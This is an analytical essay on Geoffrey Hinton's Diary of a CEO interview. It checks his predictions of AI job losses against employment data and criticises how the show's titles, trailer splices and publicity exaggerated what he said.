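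That conclusion depends on the number of complaints staying the same. The share of jobs that survive is the multiple by which demand grows divided by the multiple by which output per worker grows. If output per worker rises fivefold and demand stays the same, one job in five survives. If demand doubles, two in five do. Demand must rise fivefold to keep every job. If all the savings go to customers as lower prices, that requires customers to keep spending as much in total as before.

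The example also assumes that answering letters is the whole job. If it fills only half the week and the other work takes as long as before, the work of five people still takes three. Chatbots also help patients write complaints, so the number of letters may not stay the same.

Hinton makes an exception for healthcare. If doctors became five times as efficient, he says, everyone could have five times as much healthcare for the same price, and people would want it. He thinks most jobs are not like this. His prediction of job losses depends heavily on that claim, but he gives no evidence for it.

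### The cash-machine objection

People who doubt that technology destroys jobs often point to cash machines. The economist James Bessen found that the average American city branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them, which made up for most of the loss. Hinton accepts the example and says that tellers moved on to more interesting work.

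Hinton replies that AI is more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can make a living digging ditches by hand, because a machine does it much better. A cash machine does only one of a teller's tasks, but Hinton expects AI to do all "mundane intellectual labour", meaning routine office work. Any new office job would then have to be one that AI couldn't do, and "you'd have to be very skilled" to have it. When Bartlett repeats the popular line that your job will be taken by a person using AI, not by AI itself, Hinton agrees but says many jobs will need far fewer people.

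The history of tellers since then gives Hinton some support. Once customers could bank online, they had less reason to visit a branch, and the number of American tellers fell from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to under 400,000. The occupation survived a machine that did part of the work, but shrank when online banking made much of the work unnecessary. Whether AI has the first effect or the second depends on how much of each job it can do and whether customers will accept it in place of a person.

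### What has happened to jobs

There is no mass unemployment yet. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the US unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the American economy has added 4.4 million jobs. It cites a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that white-collar employment is 1.5 million below where its pre-pandemic growth would have taken it. Companies mostly reduced hiring rather than laying people off. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

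**Graduates.** Hinton mentions an Atlantic article about graduates struggling to find work, and says that AI may be part of the reason. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best evidence for this, using records from the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The falls were concentrated where AI replaces people's work rather than assisting it. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole company, and the result holds when technology firms are excluded, so a slump in that industry can't be the whole explanation.

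Other studies found much smaller effects. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale and Brookings reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT came out. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who studied Danish records up to 2024, found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll study, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, and a company that stops recruiting them can leave everyone else's pay and hours unchanged.

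**Call centres.** "If I worked in a call centre, I'd be terrified," Hinton says. Worldwide headcount is now 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, and the latest fall is the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing, so a general slowdown probably doesn't explain the decline. Half of the workers who leave call centres in those countries end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

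The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell nearly 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to about 2,753,000 by early 2026, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Turnover in American call centres is 30 to 45% a year, so an employer can shrink its workforce quickly just by not replacing people who leave.

Some economists think cheaper service will increase demand and protect jobs. They point to the Philippines, where employment in the industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and some of the growth may be work that moved from richer countries. A LessWrong post, *where will call center workers go*, argues that the number of calls to answer is fixed, and that AI will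 answer them for pennies when a person costs $2 to $10 a call. It also notes that a few companies dismissed their call-centre staff and soon had to rehire them. Hinton seems to be right about the direction, but a fall of about 5% in under three years is much smaller than the collapse he describes.

**Paralegals.** Hinton says that legal assistants are "not going to be needed for very long". In 2025, however, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected little or no change in their number between 2024 and 2034. Such projections rely on past trends and would probably miss a sudden change, so they are only weak evidence against his claim.

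Near the end of the interview, Bartlett says the chief executive of a well-known company told him privately that it had gone from just over 7,000 employees to 3,600 because AI agents could handle 80% of customer service inquiries. By Bartlett's account, about 2,000 of the lost jobs had gone by the previous year. He doesn't name the company, so nobody can check the story, and an executive may prefer to credit AI for cuts that had other causes.

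In October 2025, Hinton told Bloomberg that the big companies' investments in AI cannot pay off unless AI replaces human labour, as Ma (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech giants can't profit from their astronomical investments*. This explains why companies would want to replace workers, but doesn't show that they will succeed. They could lose the money, or earn it back from customers who use AI to produce more with the same staff.

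### Why plumbers

Hinton's career advice is to train as a plumber, because it will be a long time before AI is as good as people at handling physical things. Plumbers work in cramped spaces on pipes that differ from house to house, and a mistake can cause a flood. In The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton also tells young people to follow their hearts, but those lines are almost certainly Musk's, from a clip that Bartlett plays at that point.

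Robots are improving. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen before, and later that year the robot maker Figure said its robots had spent months loading metal parts at a BMW factory. Both accounts come from the companies themselves. Putting the same kind of part in the same place all day is also much easier than finding a leak behind a wall. For someone choosing a trade, the advice still looks sound. American plumbers earned a median of about $63,000 in 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers.

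Retraining as a plumber can't work for everyone. The United States has about half a million plumbers, a third as many as the 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass study counts as missing. If even a small share of office workers retrained, they would push down plumbers' pay. Customers who had lost their own jobs would also put off repairs.

### Income without work

Hinton expects the gains to go to companies that supply or use AI, while the people AI replaces become poorer. Bartlett suggests a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Hinton calls it a good start, since it "stops people starving", but says that many people's dignity depends on their jobs and that they would be unhappy being paid to sit around.

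Finland tested part of this in 2017 and 2018, when it gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. They reported being more satisfied with their lives than other unemployed people did, so money without work can help. But in 2014, Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became happier when they reached retirement. Their days and incomes hardly changed, but nobody expected them to work any more. Hinton therefore seems right that losing a job hurts people in ways that money doesn't fix, but some of that hurt comes from the social expectation to work, which might weaken if most people had no job.

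Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, would rather keep people employed than pay them for losing their jobs. In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, he proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. That would address Hinton's worry about dignity for as long as there is useful work that people do better than AI or that others prefer a person to do.

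## How the episode was titled, clipped and watched

The Diary of a CEO released the interview as "Godfather of AI: I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" The title reflects Hinton's alarm, but he never says in the interview that people have lost control. His closing message begins "There's still a chance", and his case for spending heavily on safety research makes sense only if that is true.

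The rest of the publicity has similar problems. The table compares the title and description from The Diary Of A CEO with the transcript in The Singju Post.

| Publicity | Conversation |
|---|---|
| "We've Already Lost Control!" | "There's still a chance" of developing AI that won't want to take over |
| A "real 20% chance" of human extinction | "10 to 20%", which is "just gut" |
| Speaking out "got him SILENCED" | Google encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety |
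| "The deep REGRET he feels for helping create AI" | He doesn't feel "particularly guilty", though it makes him sad |
| He "breaks his silence" | He had been giving public warnings for two years |

The 20% is the top of Hinton's range, and calling it "real" makes a guess sound like a measurement. The closest he comes to describing silencing is his remark that people who work for a big company censor themselves. He held himself back in this way until he left Google in 2023. Near the end of the interview, he says his advantage over researchers still in the industry is that he can speak freely: "I'm older, so I'm unemployed".

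The claim about regret has some basis outside the interview, since The New York Times reported in May 2023 that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. But he tells Bartlett that forty years ago nobody expected AI to advance so fast, and that he didn't knowingly build something that might wipe people out. When Bartlett asks what he would have done differently, Hinton says he wishes he had spent more time with his wife and children.

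The show could have taken a frightening title from Hinton's own words. He says that "unless we do something soon, we're near the end", and that when he feels slightly depressed he thinks "people are toast".

### The trailer

The video opens with a trailer of about two minutes, which begins with Bartlett asking what Hinton would tell people about their careers in a world of superintelligence. Hinton answers, "Train to be a plumber", and Bartlett says he is going to become one. The editors took these lines from three different parts of the conversation. In the full interview, Hinton gives that answer more than half an hour after the careers question, when Bartlett asks what he would tell his children if they didn't have money. This splice is harmless, because Hinton also recommends plumbing in reply to the careers question.

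Another splice changes Hinton's apparent reason for leaving Google. In the trailer, Bartlett asks why he left, and Hinton replies, "So that I could talk freely at a conference." In the full conversation, about an hour and a quarter later, he gives his age as the main reason, and the conference explains only the timing. Next in the trailer, Bartlett asks what he wanted to talk about, and Hinton appears to say, "How dangerous AI could be." He actually replied "AI safety", and the words in the trailer come from an earlier answer about his current mission. Someone who saw only the trailer would think he had resigned to warn the world.

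### The second title, and how the show tests titles

The show later changed the episode's YouTube title to "Godfather of AI: They Keep Silencing Me But I'm Trying to Warn Them!" A copy of the listing from 14 October 2025 had the original title, and another copy had the new one by 17 April 2026. The change probably came between those dates, but this is uncertain because sites often keep whichever title they saved first. Summify's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a list of videos that mention him, still had the old title in August 2026.

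The new title drops the claim that people have lost control. But it attributes the least accurate line in the description to Hinton, as a complaint about something still happening. He makes no such complaint in the interview.

The way the show usually tests titles helps explain ones like these. According to *GRACE ANDREWS*, a piece in the newsletter Growing Viral that retells an interview with the show's marketer, the team writes 20 to 100 titles and spends a little money advertising each one. It uses the title that gets the most clicks, then chooses the thumbnail the same way.

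Bartlett told an audience in Sydney in 2024 that he keeps a trackpad under his thumb while recording and presses it when a guest says something good. His team then uses AI to turn the sentence into Facebook adverts. He said this had raised the share of people who clicked from 1 or 2% to 20%, according to B&T's *The Diary Of A CEO Host Steven Bartlett Reveals the “1% Move”*.

The team tests trailers too. For an episode with the writer Brené Brown, it compared a trailer that told people what they would learn with a more mysterious one. The mysterious one had a 15% higher click rate and three times as many viewers, according to JournalismUK's *DOAC's Anthony Smith on creating podcast trailers*.

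These accounts describe how the show generally works, and none covers the Hinton episode. But if a team drafts dozens of titles and picks the one that gets the most clicks, an exaggerated title will beat an accurate one whenever it draws slightly more people, unless somebody rules it out first. According to Google's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, YouTube's own tests pick the version with the most watch time. That should count against a title that disappoints viewers and makes them leave early. It would do little about "They Keep Silencing Me", because viewers have to watch most of the interview to find out that the title isn't true.

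Matt Lakajev, who runs a company called Seven Figure Creators, makes a broader version of this criticism in Lee's (2026) article *From credibility to clickbait*. He says anyone who keeps testing headlines forever will end up with "World War III or porn". His example is an episode with the geopolitical commentator Jiang Xueqin, which the show promoted as if Jiang were announcing a world war, although Lakajev says Jiang doesn't say that. Lakajev's theory about what the brain notices first is rather loose, but the Hinton episode has the same gap between promotion and content.

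### Views and viewer-minutes

The YouTube page of The Diary Of A CEO (2025) showed 9.21 million views on 27 August 2025, ten weeks after release. A site that summarises podcasts listed the video at 12 million by 18 May 2026. About three-quarters of those views therefore came in the first ten weeks, at an average of nearly 130,000 a day, compared with about 11,000 a day afterwards. At the slower rate, the video would have about 14 million views by December 2026, but interest in old videos usually fades. These figures exclude podcast app listeners.

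A view means that someone played at least part of the video, and one person can account for several views. The careers charity 80,000 Hours (2025) published unusually full data for its film about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. The film had 8.9 million views, but people watched only 29% of it on average. They watched for 1.4 million hours in total, or between nine and ten minutes per view.

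Viewer-minutes allow a better comparison between videos of different lengths. They are the number of views multiplied by the video's length and by the average share watched. For the Hinton interview:

12 million views × 90 minutes × 1/3 = 360 million viewer-minutes

The one-third figure is an assumption because the show has not released its own. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), used the same share for channels that had not sent data, based on conversations with video creators. One third may be too high for a 90-minute conversation. One podcaster replied that people watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. At 12%, the Hinton interview would have about 130 million viewer-minutes.

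| Video or channel | Viewer-minutes | Share watched |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton interview, higher estimate | 360 million | One third, assumed |
| Hinton interview, lower estimate | 130 million | 12%, borrowed from another podcast |
| 80,000 Hours' film on AI 2027 | 84 million | 29%, measured |
| Robert Miles's whole channel, to September 2025 | 31.6 million | One third, assumed |

Miles has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, and almost everyone Abramovitch asked named him first. Even on the lower estimate, people spent about four times as long watching this interview as his entire channel. Abramovitch thinks a dollar of YouTube advertising buys about eight viewer-minutes, so the same viewing time would have cost between $16 million and $45 million.

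But viewer-minutes may overstate the impact of long interviews. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), a reply to Abramovitch, cites Michael Dickens's objection that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first.

The first third of the interview lasts 30 minutes, and the YouTube chapter about stopping AI from taking over starts at 30:15. Someone who watched exactly the first third would have heard Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes people out, but not the main discussion of whether researchers can prevent it. Viewing habits vary, though: many people leave in the first few minutes, some stay to the end and others skip to a chapter that interests them. Hinton's advice to press governments for safety work first comes more than half an hour in, so fewer people probably heard it than heard the trailer.

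### Clips and headlines

The show and other accounts posted clips of the interview on several platforms. There is no reliable total for the clips' views, but they could easily have reached more people than the full video. JournalismUK reports that a clip from the show's episode with the singer Louis Tomlinson got 40 million views and engagements across all platforms, a figure that includes likes and comments as well as views.

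Hinton's remarks about work drew attention in that week's news coverage. Business Insider's headline was about his advice to train as a plumber, and Entrepreneur's was about the jobs AI would replace. Hinton spends only a few sentences on plumbing, and far longer on regulation and the need for safety research. But readers can use career advice, and it is funny coming from a Nobel laureate. He had also been calling for safety research since 2023, so it was no longer news. Two headlines are a small sample, but the show's editors evidently also thought plumbing would attract an audience, since they put it at the start of the trailer.

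### Later AI episodes and the show's standards

Bartlett later interviewed several other people who are alarmed about AI, including former Google executive Mo Gawdat, former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, and computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. He has also had sceptical guests, such as marketing professor Scott Galloway and Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks the AI business is a bubble. Regular viewers would therefore have heard some disagreement that people who watched only the Hinton episode would have missed.

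When Bartlett promoted the Russell episode in December 2025, he wrote that millions had listened to Hinton and other safety experts, which showed him "how concerned and curious the public really is". The audience is better evidence of curiosity than of concern, because people also click on things they don't believe. In the same post, he acknowledged that he invests in AI companies while interviewing people who warn about them, and called the contradiction "real". He also mentioned estimates of "up to a 25% chance" of human extinction, again giving only the top of a range.

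After the BBC's 2024 investigation of health episodes of The Diary of a CEO, the show's production company, Flight Studio, replied that it researches guests thoroughly and offers them freedom of expression. This partly defends letting guests talk without interruption, but it doesn't cover the titles and descriptions, which the show writes itself. In the Hinton episode, his claims were usually more careful than those in the publicity.

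### Whether the interview changed opinion

YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned in June 2025 that AI might end the human race, up from March and close to the 46% who said the same in 2023. The polls don't show whether Hinton's interview contributed to the rise. Nobody questioned before 16 June could have seen it. Even if YouGov questioned everyone after that date, the comparison covers three months of other news about AI and does not separate people who watched from people who didn't.

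The size of the audience also limits how much the video alone could have raised national concern. The video had 9.21 million views by late August, and one percentage point of American adults is about 2.6 million people. If every view had come from a different American adult, and the video had worried each of them for the first time, national concern would have risen by about three and a half points. The true effect must have been much smaller, because many viewers live elsewhere, left early or were already worried. Clips and news reports could have added to it, but nobody has measured by how much.

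A Pew Research Center survey gives a good baseline because it ran from 9 to 15 June 2025, ending the day before the episode came out. Half of Americans already said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, about the same as in 2023. In August 2025, 71% told Reuters and Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. There is no matching question from before the interview, so that figure can't show whether Hinton made any difference.

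There is better evidence that messages like his can change minds, at least briefly. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's 2025 paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe, and no less worried about immediate harms such as misinformation. This counts against the common complaint that Hinton's talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. But reading headlines in a survey is very different from choosing to watch a long interview, and any change of opinion may not last.

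Hinton wants people to press their governments about AI. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* describes a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that did little except urge viewers to email their representatives about AI. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails. A polished film by the channel Rational Animations, made with the campaign group ControlAI, had 1.4 million views but apparently led to far fewer emails, probably because only Siliconversations made the request the whole point of its video. Hinton mentions pressing governments only briefly. The description under his interview links to Bartlett's diary, his conversation cards and three sponsors, but has no link for contacting a politician.
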